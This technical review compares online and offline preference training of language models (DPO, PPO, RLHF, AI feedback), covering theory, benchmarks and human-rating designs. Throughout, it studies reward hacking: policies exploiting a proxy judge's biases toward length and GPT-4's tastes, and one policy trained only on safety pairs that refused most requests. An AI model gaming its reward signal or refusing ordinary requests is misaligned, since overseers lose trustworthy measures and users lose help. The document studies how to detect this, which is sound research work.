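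Online training still did better than offline training in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in both arms and GPT-4o to judge quality. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and trained on the same pairs, so the set-up was close to what the theorem assumes. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. They did only one round of sampling instead of sampling continuously, so they tested a milder form of online training than Tang and colleagues used.

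One round of online training from the starting model beat offline DPO with the same number of updates. Another round, which began from the offline DPO policy, improved that policy without new human labels and beat a second epoch of DPO. Because this round was regularized towards the offline policy, it could drift further from the starting model. To check whether the gain came from GPT-4o's own preferences, the researchers also measured how well the policy fitted the preference data, with a penalty for drift. The extra round improved that measure too. But the measure of fit covers only responses in the dataset, so a reward-model error on a new kind of response could still go undetected.

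Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the online training data by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimization easier. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, the researchers replaced the original pairs with pairs written only by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline policy.

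### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their own explanation starts from the claim that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a reward model could learn a simple, roughly correct rule from a limited set of pairs. Online training could then search only among policies that are optimal for such rules. Offline training has to learn the writing behaviour directly from the same pairs, so it has many more policies to choose from and is more likely to settle on a bad one.

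Some of their evidence supports this directly. Reward models gave more accurate probabilities for held-out preferences than policies trained as classifiers on the same data, and were better at picking the best of several new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost equally good summaries, and a much larger one did no better. Tang and colleagues similarly found that the proxy judge classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size.

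The explanation predicts that online training should lose its lead when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that writing one involves very little planning. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the policy's summary. To judge by this formula, a model would need to know the reference, and with the reference it could easily write a high-scoring summary. The online round brought no improvement, although another epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

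Both results fit, but each could have another explanation. Two-word summaries leave little room for a policy to drift into unfamiliar text, so they would also shrink a lead that comes from sampling. With ROUGE-L, the reward model isn't given the reference, so its scores may have been too poor to help. A further test would be to add labels until offline training could learn to write well directly, at which point the lead should vanish. The lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points across the dataset sizes the researchers tried, but they think summarization needs far more labels than the dataset has, so the prediction remains untested.

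This explanation doesn't fully fit the shuffled-log result. If the lead came entirely from a reward model that had learned a good rule, its judgments should have been nearly as useful in a different order, but under IPO they weren't. The theorem can't account for this because it assumes perfect optimization, and the trained policies are far from perfect. Tang and colleagues found that even their online policies couldn't rank their own samples significantly better than chance, though a theoretically optimal policy could. The two explanations are compatible if the reward model supplies useful judgments and fresh sampling applies them to responses where the loss can use them.

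### When each method wins in theory

The theorem also depends on the reward model and the policy having the same representational limits. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when either model cannot represent what it needs to. They compare offline DPO, online DPO and two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which fits a reward model and then optimizes the policy against it. They measure quality as the true reward minus the KL penalty and assume unlimited data.

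| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse, and online DPO doesn't always fix this |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, with the same limits | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
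| No | No, with different limits | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

Their small example shows how DPO can lose with unlimited data and correct labels. There are two good answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each worth 1, and a bad answer, $a_3$, worth 0. The starting model gives all three equal probability. The policy's score for $a_3$ must always lie halfway between its scores for $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the policy has only one number, $h$, to learn. Its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to $e^h$, $e^{-h}$ and $1$.

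In the DPO loss, the preference for $a_1$ over $a_3$ pulls $h$ up and the preference for $a_2$ over $a_3$ pulls it down equally, so $h$ stays at 0 and the policy doesn't change. A third of its answers are bad, for an average reward of 0.67. RLHF with the correct reward can favor one good answer over the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best choice is $h = 10$, where the policy gives $a_1$ almost every time, or $h = -10$, where it gives $a_2$. The average reward is then nearly 1, or 0.89 after the KL penalty.

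The RLHF policy wrongly ranks $a_2$ below $a_3$, but this does almost no harm because it gives neither answer. Tang and colleagues observed the same separation between ranking and writing in real models. If the limit applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the advantage reverses. The reward model then gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

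Online DPO can win with different rewards. Suppose $a_1$ is worth 24, $a_2$ 12 and $a_3$ 0, with $\beta = 1$, the same limit on both models, and $h$ confined to between $-2$ and $2$. Offline DPO samples all pairs equally often and settles at $h \approx 0.76$, with an average reward of about 15.8. In online DPO, $a_1$ becomes more common during training, so the pairs of $a_2$ and $a_3$ that keep $h$ low become rare. The policy reaches the limit of $h = 2$, with an average reward of about 21.0.

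Both methods learn from true preferences here, so the lead comes from sampling, without any exploitation of a judge's errors. This also makes the example more favourable to online DPO than ordinary practice, where an imperfect proxy judge labels the fresh pairs.

Shi and colleagues also found support for the claim that judging is easier to learn when data is limited. In their construction, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the true reward. A reward model can take advantage of this and needs roughly on the order of $k \log d$ pairs, while a policy trained directly needs a number proportional to $d$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constants, that is about 35 pairs against 1,000. They designed the starting model so that the ideal policy would depend on many features, so the result proves that a large difference is possible but not that it is typical. In a small experiment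 with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, reward models also did better than DPO when pairs were scarce.

### Correcting offline training by reweighting

If offline training fails because its pairs no longer resemble the policy's outputs, giving more weight to the pairs that still resemble them might fix it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* tests this idea. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by how much more likely it is under the first than under the second.

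The paper traces the problem to the part of the offline loss that limits drift. Near the start of training, the DPO and IPO losses contain a term proportional to $(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l))^2$. When the current policy wrote the response pairs, the gradient of this term matches that of a KL penalty, up to a constant. When the starting model wrote them, the match holds only while the policy stays close to that model. Once the policy moves further away, the term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise that of responses outside the dataset. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which the probability of winning responses fell. In a four-answer example with small $\beta$, the gradient of the offline term could point away from that of the KL penalty.

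The remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} = e^{\,s_\theta(y_w) + s_\theta(y_l)}$$

A pair whose responses have become 10 and 5 times less likely gets a weight of 1/50. If the starting model and the policy can produce the same responses, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average. In practice a few pairs can have very large weights, so the method caps the weights, which makes training more stable but the correction less exact.

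According to the paper, the weighted losses reduce overoptimization, especially when little else limits drift, and do so better than other offline methods designed for the same purpose. This supports the sampling explanation, because the method has no proxy judge to exploit. But the comparison is with other offline methods, so it doesn't show how much of the online lead the correction recovers.

Reweighting also has limits. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its responses with a certain phrase, and the trained policy always uses it but is otherwise unchanged. Both responses contain the phrase in about one pair in 10,000. In a dataset of 92,000 pairs, the size of the summarization set that Rafailov and colleagues used, about nine pairs would have a weight of 10,000 each and the rest would have a weight of zero. Capping the weights makes them less extreme, but it can't supply verdicts on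 responses that the dataset lacks. Reweighting should therefore help most while the policy is still near the starting model, where ordinary offline training already works fairly well.

### What each cause predicts for the proxy–gold gap

The possible causes make different predictions about the gold lead and the surplus. More than one cause can operate in the same run.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Evidence so far |
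|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples suit the loss better | A gold lead appears even when the gold judge labels both arms' pairs, and shrinks when the samples are out of date | Shuffled log, under IPO; pairs from the strong policy |
| Judging is easier to learn than writing | A gold lead appears when labels are scarce, and disappears when judging is as hard as writing or labels are plentiful | Two-word and ROUGE-L tests fit; the lead did not shrink with more labels |
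| Offline losses stop limiting drift | The offline gold score falls as drift grows, and reweighting slows the fall | Reweighted losses reduced overoptimization |
| Online training finds the proxy's errors | The surplus grows during training, and a more accurate proxy reduces it | The proxy's accuracy fell during online training; no direct test of the surplus |

The tests of the first three causes support the view that part of the online lead is real. But neither Swamy and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues compare the two arms' gaps between proxy and gold scores, so the amount of exploitation remains unknown.

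A more accurate proxy would help separate the causes. If the lead comes from fresh samples or from the ease of judging, a better proxy should raise the gold lead and reduce the surplus. If it comes mostly from exploitation, the proxy lead should shrink and the gold lead should stay small. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy judge to widen the gold lead, but they did not test this.

Another way to separate them is to train four policies, one for each combination of fresh or shuffled samples and gold or proxy verdicts. Tang and colleagues already trained three of these, since the opponent in their evaluations learned online from the gold judge. The fourth would train on the shuffled log of that opponent's run. If shuffling hurt as much with gold verdicts as with proxy verdicts, the damage could not be due to the proxy's errors. Scoring all four policies with the proxy as well as the gold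 judge would directly measure how much they exploit the proxy.

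## Checking the lead against stronger judges and outside tests

If online training produces better text, it should keep its lead under a different scorer. Most teams can have a stronger language model compare the answers, or use tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass unit tests or math problems with known answers.

### What each check can detect

A stronger language-model judge can score any response, including the open-ended ones that most preference training is meant to improve. It may detect padding that a small reward model rewards. But it can share the proxy's biases, especially if the proxy was trained on its labels. Many preference datasets use GPT-4's labels, and the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark has often used GPT-4 as its judge. A policy that learns GPT-4's preferences will score well both with a proxy trained on those labels and on the benchmark.

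A confident tone doesn't help a wrong answer pass a unit test or match an answer key. But these tests cover only part of what users ask for, and they measure formatting as well as ability. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a starting model with 3 billion parameters solved 62.9% of the GSM8K math problems when the scorer searched its text for the answer, but only 10.7% when the scorer required the exact format. A policy could therefore gain a lot on the strict score by learning the format alone, so it is worth scoring both ways.

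How to interpret an online lead on a checkable test depends on what supplied the reward in training. If a reward model did, the policies were never optimized against the test, so exploiting the reward model can't easily explain the lead. If the tests themselves supplied the reward, there was almost no proxy error to exploit, so the lead shows how much fresh sampling helps on its own. Published studies use both designs, sometimes in the same paper.

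### Policies that PPO's penalty rules out

In early 2024, DPO held many of the best academic results, although OpenAI had used PPO to train ChatGPT. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) investigates why. Its models are now old, but its argument and tuning results are still useful.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" proves that any policy found by fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and optimizing against it with PPO also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset. DPO can therefore settle on the same bad policies that PPO finds by exploiting the reward model. The paper also shows that DPO has solutions that PPO can't reach.

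Their example, like the earlier one with responses A, B and C, includes a response that nobody judged. The starting model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the probability each and never writes $y_3$. The dataset contains a single pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the policy writes $y_1$ with probability $a$ and $y_2$ with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is as small as possible whenever $b = 0$. A policy that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't reach this policy, because its KL divergence from a model that never writes $y_3$ would be infinite.

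The example depends on the starting model giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty discourages $y_3$ but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the starting model writes $y_3$ once in a million samples and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model scores $y_3$ about 1.5 above $y_1$, PPO's best policy writes $y_3$ nine times as often as $y_1$, since $\frac{10^{-6}}{0.5}\, e^{1.53/0.1} \approx 9$. An error of that size is plausible. When the starting model can write everything and the reward model can represent any reward, PPO and DPO have the same set of possible solutions, which agrees with the theorem of Swamy and colleagues.

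The remaining difference is in which solution training tends to find. Xu and colleagues ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO and the learned reward model both overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of such responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept them rare.

They found a similar weakness in DPO on APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests. DPO solved 0.24% of the problems when it started from a 13-billion-parameter code model that had not been fine-tuned on the task, and 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned one. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. Offline training needed a starting model close to the data, as Tang and colleagues also found.

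### The settings that made PPO competitive

Xu and colleagues then made three changes to a standard PPO set-up:

1. They normalized the advantages, which means rescaling them within each batch so that a few extreme values don't dominate the update.
2. They raised the batch size from 64 to 512.
3. They let the reference model in the KL penalty follow the policy slowly, as a running average of its parameters. The penalty then restrains fast movement more than total drift, so this PPO arm has a looser hold on the policy than its $\beta$ suggests, and a team matching arms by KL has to measure drift from the original starting model.

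The table adds one change at a time. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that was built by the OpenAssistant project and not used in training. The code columns give the share of problems where at least one attempt passed the tests, with five attempts per problem on APPS and a thousand on CodeContests, a harder set.

| Policy | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
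|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Tuning PPO made little difference on dialogue, where standard PPO was already well ahead of DPO's 0.611. On code, standard PPO did much worse than the model it started from. A version of DPO that trains on the model's own samples solved 34.2% of the introductory problems with the same 34-billion-parameter model, so it would have easily beaten standard PPO but lost to tuned PPO by 10 points. Changing three settings that many papers mention only in an appendix can therefore reverse a published comparison on code.

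### Dialogue and code results

For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. By the OpenAssistant score, PPO gained 0.186 over the starting model and DPO gained 0.079, less than half as much. The difference was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge. Against the starting model, PPO won 58 comparisons in 100 and lost 13, while DPO won 53 and lost 16. In log-odds of the decided comparisons, those gains are 1.50 and 1.20. When PPO and DPO were compared directly, PPO won 42, DPO won 30, and the other 28 were ties because GPT-4's choice changed when the order was swapped. PPO won 58% of the decided comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the GPT-4 result is compatible with no lead.

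The code results are clearer. On CodeContests, where models could submit only ten of a thousand programs to the hidden tests, the starting model solved 15.2% of problems and PPO solved 22.4%. Iterative DPO, which samples programs from the model and uses the tests to label them, solved 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none, and its output included many meaningless snippets. It trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have looked little like what the model would write.

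PPO's reward on code came from unit tests, so errors in a learned judge can't explain its lead. But the size of the lead depends on the model. With 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, slightly less than the starting model's 30.0%. DPO's failure also looks like a collapse, and its score of zero is better evidence about that particular run than about the value of fresh samples in general.

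A policy can also pass an outside test without giving useful answers. In an experiment on safety data, Xu and colleagues removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label. The reward model then learned only about safety, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. An evaluation model rated 94.9% of its responses safe, but the policy's helpfulness score fell from 1.69 to −8.04.

### The same data, eleven benchmarks

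Ivison and colleagues made the broader comparison in 2024. They started every arm from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs in each dataset. PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs and sampled responses to the same prompts, so both arms had the same labels. They tuned both methods in pilot runs and tested the trained models on eleven benchmarks, grouped by type of task.

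| Type of task | Average PPO lead over DPO (points) | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| Average | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

PPO's overall lead over DPO is small but statistically significant, according to the researchers. Coding is the only type of task on which PPO led with every dataset. The safety lead comes almost entirely from one dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell much further than PPO's. The reasoning lead also depends on one dataset.

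More than half of PPO's coding lead comes from DPO scoring below the starting model. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding. Averaged over the datasets, PPO raised this to 46.4, and DPO lowered it to 43.5. On reasoning, the researchers noticed that PPO policies were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, even without examples of that style in the prompt. This may explain their gains.

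The instruction-following average combines two versions of AlpacaEval, scored by a language model, with IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeyed instructions such as a minimum word count. PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the earlier version, but it led by only 0.1 on the average of all three tests, so it must have trailed DPO on IFEval by about 3 points or more.

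Longer answers could partly explain why PPO did better with the judge. AlpacaEval 2 applies a statistical correction for length, but the earlier version doesn't, and Ivison and colleagues don't report how long each arm's responses were. During training, they gave a large negative reward to any response over 1,024 tokens, but this doesn't discourage padding below that limit. Length can't account for the coding lead, since extra words don't help code pass unit tests.

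### A better reward model

Ivison and colleagues also replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, trained on the same UltraFeedback data, which GPT-4 had rated. PPO's average lead over DPO grew from 1.2 points to 1.8, and its lead on reasoning grew from 1.1 to 3.0. Most of the extra gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, and the other categories changed little. A real lead should grow with a better reward model, so the reasoning result is encouraging. However, they also used a weaker KL penalty with the larger reward model, after finding that the weaker penalty gave worse results with the smaller one.

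Accuracy on a standard test of reward models was a poor guide to the policy's quality. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which checks whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. The UltraFeedback reward model of the same size scored 61.0 but produced a slightly better policy. The choice of test also changed which large reward model looked best. The policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter mixed-data reward model had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the four, 31.6%, but solved only 51.5% of GSM8K.

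### How often the samples need refreshing

Both 2024 studies give some evidence on how fresh the training samples need to be. Ivison and colleagues sped up PPO by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, which meant some updates used responses from a few steps earlier. Training took a fifth of the time, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests, iterative DPO, which used a reward model to label new samples, scored 0.678, compared with 0.611 for offline DPO and 0.718 for PPO.

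In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses of varying freshness. A copy of the model being trained generated the responses, and the researchers updated this copy every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never updated, because the starting model then writes every response.

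For chat, the openly available reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses in every arm, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. In this shared-proxy design, the arms differ in sampling but not in judge. The proxy's scores, corrected for length, also determined which checkpoints were selected. Two OpenAI models not used in training, GPT-4-1106 and the newer GPT-4o, judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. For math, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, both in training and in testing on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

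| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | – | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
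| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Regular refreshing recovered most of the lead. On AlpacaEval 2, refreshing every 5 or 10 steps recovered between 85% and 103% of the gap between offline and online DPO, depending on the judge. The exception is Arena-Hard under GPT-4o, where refreshing every 10 steps recovered only 39%. Refreshing every 100 steps was enough on math but too unstable on chat with the researchers' settings, perhaps because 32 steps already covered their 1,000 prompts once.

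This fits Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which slightly outdated samples did little harm. It also helps efficiency, because a team can generate the responses for a whole interval in parallel.

In the math comparison, the refreshed and online DPO arms also updated the reference model in the DPO loss, while the offline arm kept the original. Without this update, the online arm's responses became extremely short and its accuracy fell. So some of the math lead may come from updating the reference rather than from fresh samples. In the chat experiments, every arm kept the reference fixed.

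### The judged lead and the checkable lead

The studies differ in their reward as well as in their test, so the leads are easier to read with both in view.

| Comparison | Reward in training | Test | Online lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue, PPO against DPO | Reward model | GPT-4, direct comparison | 12 (42 wins to 30) |
| Xu and colleagues, introductory APPS, PPO against iterative DPO | Unit tests | Unit tests | 10.2 |
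| Ivison and colleagues, PPO against DPO | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 3.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO against DPO | Reward model | Coding tests | 2.9 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat, online against offline DPO | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | 21.8 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, math, online against offline DPO | Answer checker | MATH500 | 5.0 |

The Meta study's chat lead is more than four times its math lead, but that alone is not evidence that online training exploited the reward model, because the gains over the starting model were also larger on chat. In log-odds, online DPO gained 1.72 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge, and offline DPO gained 0.83. On MATH500 the gains were 0.46 and 0.25. Online training gained roughly twice as much as offline training on both benchmarks, and the math result involved almost no proxy error. The size of the chat lead does depend on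 the judge, at 1.46 in log-odds with GPT-4-1106 and 0.89 with GPT-4o.

Tracking judged and checkable scores during training gives better evidence of exploitation. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three epochs with their best reward model. AlpacaEval 2 rose throughout, but IFEval peaked after about half an epoch and GSM8K after one, and both then fell. Similarly, the weakest KL penalty gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score but lower GSM8K accuracy. The researchers attribute the divergence to the reward model having learned the preferences of GPT-4, which was also the benchmark's judge. Choosing the training length by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have favored three epochs or more.

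The Meta study found an even larger loss. Online DPO on chat alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4, with GPT-4o as the judge, but lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the researchers continued training a math-trained policy on chat, its accuracy fell from 58.7% to 33.3%. Responses also grew longer during online chat training, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's bias towards length.

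The chat gains could be real even though math accuracy fell, because a policy can get better at conversation while getting worse at arithmetic or no longer giving answers in the format the checker expects. The study doesn't report the offline chat policy's math accuracy, so we can't tell whether online training lowered math accuracy more than offline training did. Training on both tasks together from the start avoided most of the loss. That policy scored 57.3% on MATH500, and its 57.1 on Arena-Hard was higher than the score from training on chat alone. The researchers suspect that a checkable reward helps on chat benchmarks because they include some math and coding questions.

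A team can also test for exploitation of the judge more directly by taking the chat prompts that have a correct answer, having the judge compare the two arms' responses, and checking both answers separately. If the judge often prefers a wrong online response to a correct offline one, part of the judged lead is exploitation. Comparing separate benchmarks can't show this, because the judge and the answer key never score the same response.

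### A 2026 comparison on checkable tasks

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, online training ranked first of five methods on GSM8K, the source of the training problems. On MATH, a harder benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, it ranked fourth, but all five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, less than the margin of error for any one of them.

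So a lead can disappear on a task outside the training distribution even when there was no learned judge to exploit. A team that trains on chat and finds no lead on math can't conclude that its chat lead came from exploiting the judge, because the skill may not transfer. The study has no online arm at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of the offline methods changed completely between those sizes. The method that was worst at 1.5 and 3 billion was best at 7 billion, partly because it had learned to format its answers well.

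## Checking the lead with human raters

Most chat prompts have no answer key, and a stronger language-model judge may share the proxy's biases. A team therefore eventually needs human raters to find out whether an online lead on open-ended text is real. But raters also make mistakes, some of which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Running the comparison

In the simplest design, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, one from the online policy and one from the offline policy, in random order and without knowing which is which. Comparing the two policies directly takes far fewer judgments than comparing each with a third model. Near a 50% win rate, a direct comparison on $n$ prompts measures the lead with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$ in log-odds. If each policy is instead compared with the third model on $n$ prompts, the two errors combine to about $2\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{n}$. Matching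 the precision of the direct comparison then takes twice as many prompts for each policy, or four times as many judgments in total.

Raters also disagree with each other, which hides part of a real lead. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that a single crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Suppose the online answer is truly better on 70% of prompts, and a rater spots the better answer 75% of the time. One rater per prompt then gives the online policy a win rate of 60%, and a majority vote of three gives it 64%. To show that a lead exists, it is better to spend the same money on three times as many prompts with one rater each. But a consistent judge will show a larger lead than noisy raters will, even if they share its opinions, so a team that wants to compare the size of the human and proxy leads needs several raters per prompt.

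*PolyAlign* (2026) had four raters score English responses and two score Chinese ones, on 100 prompts per language. The averaged scores were more reliable with four raters, but the researchers still caution against reading much into small differences between methods.

The way raters are chosen can bias the result. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Such a rater may well be clicking at random, so dropping them is sensible when collecting training labels, but in a study meant to check a language-model judge, the same filter would tend to remove people who disagree with the judge.

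Length needs its own control. The crowdworkers in that study preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. If the two policies' answers were equally good but the online answer was longer on 80% of prompts, this preference alone would give the online policy a win rate of about 57%. One correction is to fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \log\frac{\text{online length}}{\text{offline length}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a rater prefers the online answer. The constant $a$ is then the lead at equal length. This can correct too much, because some longer answers really do contain more. It is safer to also train an online policy that writes at the offline policy's usual length.

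### The human test of online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues ran the clearest human test of online against offline training. They trained the extra-small version of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, on summarizing Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The large version of PaLM 2 was the judge during online training. For automatic evaluation they used Gemini Pro instead, to reduce the risk of crediting a policy for exploiting the judge it had trained on.

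The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each DPO policy by reading responses and comparing Gemini Pro win rates against the starting model. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps while online DPO's kept rising, so a comparison at the last step would have overstated online DPO's lead.

Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best one. The researchers compared the policies by average score.

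| Task | Loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summarization | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summarization | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

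The paper's headline figure, a human win rate of about 66% for online over offline training, is the average of the three summarization rows. It understates the online lead because it counts ties against the online policy. The offline policies won about 4% of those comparisons on average.

Guo and colleagues don't state how many comparisons the raters made, but the percentages imply a minimum for each row. The smallest sample that matches the first row to two decimal places is 91, with 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses. The minimums for the other rows are 54, 63, 99 and 78. The true numbers could be multiples of these. Even at the minimum sizes, sampling error can't explain leads this large, though it makes the differences between rows uncertain.

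The online policies also wrote significantly longer responses. To check whether length explained the result, the researchers sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and compared the average quality scores. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at a given length. This is reassuring but not decisive, because two policies' long summaries may come from different posts.

For a second check, on the helpfulness task, the online policy was retrained with the judge instructed to prefer shorter answers. The original policy wrote about 120 tokens per answer and scored 4.08 with human raters. A version that wrote about 90 tokens scored 3.72, still above offline DPO's 3.44, and one that wrote about 40 scored 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. Some of the quality score therefore depends on length, but the policy that wrote a quarter less kept part of its lead over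 offline DPO.

### Human and automatic leads side by side

Gemini Pro always prefers one response, however slightly, while the human raters gave many ties. To compare the two sets of results, one can leave out the ties or count each as half a win.

| Task | Online win rate, Gemini Pro | Human raters, ties left out | Human raters, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 82.1% | 89.2% | 78.0% |
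| Helpfulness | 89.3% (larger policy) | 74.4% | 69.2% |
| Harmlessness | not reported | 94.0% | 78.2% |

Only the summarization row has directly comparable automatic and human leads. In log-odds, the lead is 1.52 with Gemini Pro as judge and 1.27 with human raters if their ties count as half. Splitting the automatic lead into a gold lead and a surplus, as before, gives a surplus of 0.26. Leaving out the ties raises the human lead to 2.11 and lowers the surplus to −0.59. With 91 comparisons, the margin of error on the human lead is about 0.4 with ties as half and about 0.8 without them, so neither surplus is clearly different from zero.

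This is good evidence that Gemini Pro didn't badly overrate the online summaries. It doesn't measure exploitation of PaLM 2-L, the judge that provided the training signal, because the researchers plot that judge's win rates against the starting model but don't tabulate them.

The gap in the helpfulness row is much wider, but Gemini Pro's 89.3% is for the small version of PaLM 2, one size up from the policy that people rated. Part of the gap could still be a surplus, since this is the task on which raters most often preferred the offline answer. A human test of the larger policy, or an automatic test of the smaller one, would show whether it is.

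### Sampling or a better judge?

The offline policies learned from the human preferences in the datasets, while the online policies learned from PaLM 2-L's feedback, so the online policies' lead in human ratings reflects the whole procedure, not just fresh sampling.

On summarization, the researchers kept the online procedure the same and varied the size of the training judge. Gemini Pro rated online DPO above offline DPO on 82.1% of prompts when the training judge was PaLM 2-L, on 46.7% when it was the small version, and on 35.8% when it was the extra-small one. Human raters gave the policy trained with the extra-small judge 3.41, about the same as offline DPO's 3.46. These results suggest that fresh samples weren't enough to give online DPO a lead when the training judge was weak.

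The comparison with RLHF supports this. Guo and colleagues trained the RLHF reward model on the same human preferences that offline DPO used, then ran reinforcement learning against it. This is close to the shared-label design, and the human raters found no online lead, giving RLHF a score of 3.38. When raters chose among the summaries of four policies, online DPO took 58% of the first places, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and RLAIF (reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels) 3%. The other 26% were ties. First places are a weak basis for comparing the three weaker policies, because online DPO took most of them, but RLHF and offline DPO also had similar quality scores.

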